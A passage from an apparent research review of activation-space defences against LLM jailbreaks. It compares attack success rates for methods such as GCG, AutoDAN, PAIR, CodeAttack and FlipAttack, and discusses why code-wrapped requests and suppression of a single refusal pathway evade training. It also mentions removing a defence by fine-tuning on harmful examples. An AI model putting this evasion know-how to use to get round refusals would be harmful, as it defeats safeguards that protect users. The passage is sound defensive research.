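HARC's weak point is CodeAttack, whose prompts still lay among the harmless ones after training, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer. A simple explanation is that training used plain harmful requests, and what the model learned didn't extend to requests written as code. Chua and colleagues instead argue that CodeAttack's activations are almost at right angles to both directions, which leaves the loss with little gradient. That can't be the full explanation, because the gradient of a cosine is largest when the two vectors are at right angles. On Llama 3.1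 70B, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the problem may be less severe in larger models.

Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC, but they found that someone with access to the weights could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### What transfer says about coverage gaps

ReFAT gives the best evidence here that jailbreaks share an internal mechanism. Its control received the same plain requests and refusals, so removing the refusal feature added no new kind of prompt. GCG's success rate in Gemma still fell from 54.7% to 11.6%. If jailbreaks worked only because certain prompts were missing from safety training, changing the activations for the same prompts shouldn't have helped this much.

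But the shared route doesn't account for everything. AlphaSteer is an existing defence that learns from examples how to steer jailbroken activations towards refusal. *Steering Beyond the Support* trained it for Mistral 7B on one attack, then two, then three and finally all six. The table gives StrongREJECT scores for four of the six attacks.

| Attacks in the training data | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR |
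|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 |

Training on GCG alone cut the scores of the three unseen attacks by about 40% to 50%. Adding each of these attacks to the training data then sharply cut its own score but had little effect on attacks not yet included. The attacks therefore seem to affect activations in partly similar ways. The experiment included no version trained without jailbreaks, so some of the initial drop may not come from GCG.

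Results on attacks that hide a request in code support the same conclusion. Training against the removal of one feature, or against a push towards one harmful answer, barely helped against CodeChameleon, and HARC did little against CodeAttack in the smaller models. Training against more varied perturbations helped a great deal against CodeChameleon, even though it included no coding attacks. This looks like the same coverage problem that arises with prompts, since a model trained to withstand some activation shifts can remain vulnerable to others.

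Relying on one refusal signal may be a weakness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after refusal training, FlipAttack still succeeded against Gemma 2 9B 82.0% of the time, as often as before. The paper suggests that the model still depended on one dominant refusal pathway, which an attack could suppress. The paper's own method trains on refusal features found by gradient-based search. When the researchers removed a refusal feature from four models trained this way, the models gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for other defences.

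Moving the coverage problem into activation space lets researchers measure the gaps. *Steering Beyond the Support* begins to do this by finding, for each attack, the ten directions along which the real jailbreak activations vary most, then calculating how much of each simulated activation lies along them. During training on Llama 3 8B, this overlap grew as the attacks became less successful. When the simulated jailbreaks all aimed at the same agreeable opening, the overlap grew for only a few attacks and soon levelled off, and the defence was weaker.

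The paper treats this overlap as a rough guide, not proof of cause. Overlap and robustness both increase during training, so they would tend to rise together even if neither affected the other. The measure also averages only the 20 simulated activations that best match an attack, which could hide large gaps elsewhere. A stronger test would measure the overlap for attacks such as CodeChameleon before running them and predict which ones will succeed. If the predictions held, the coverage position would gain a way to identify gaps before attacks expose them, which it lacks for most real models.
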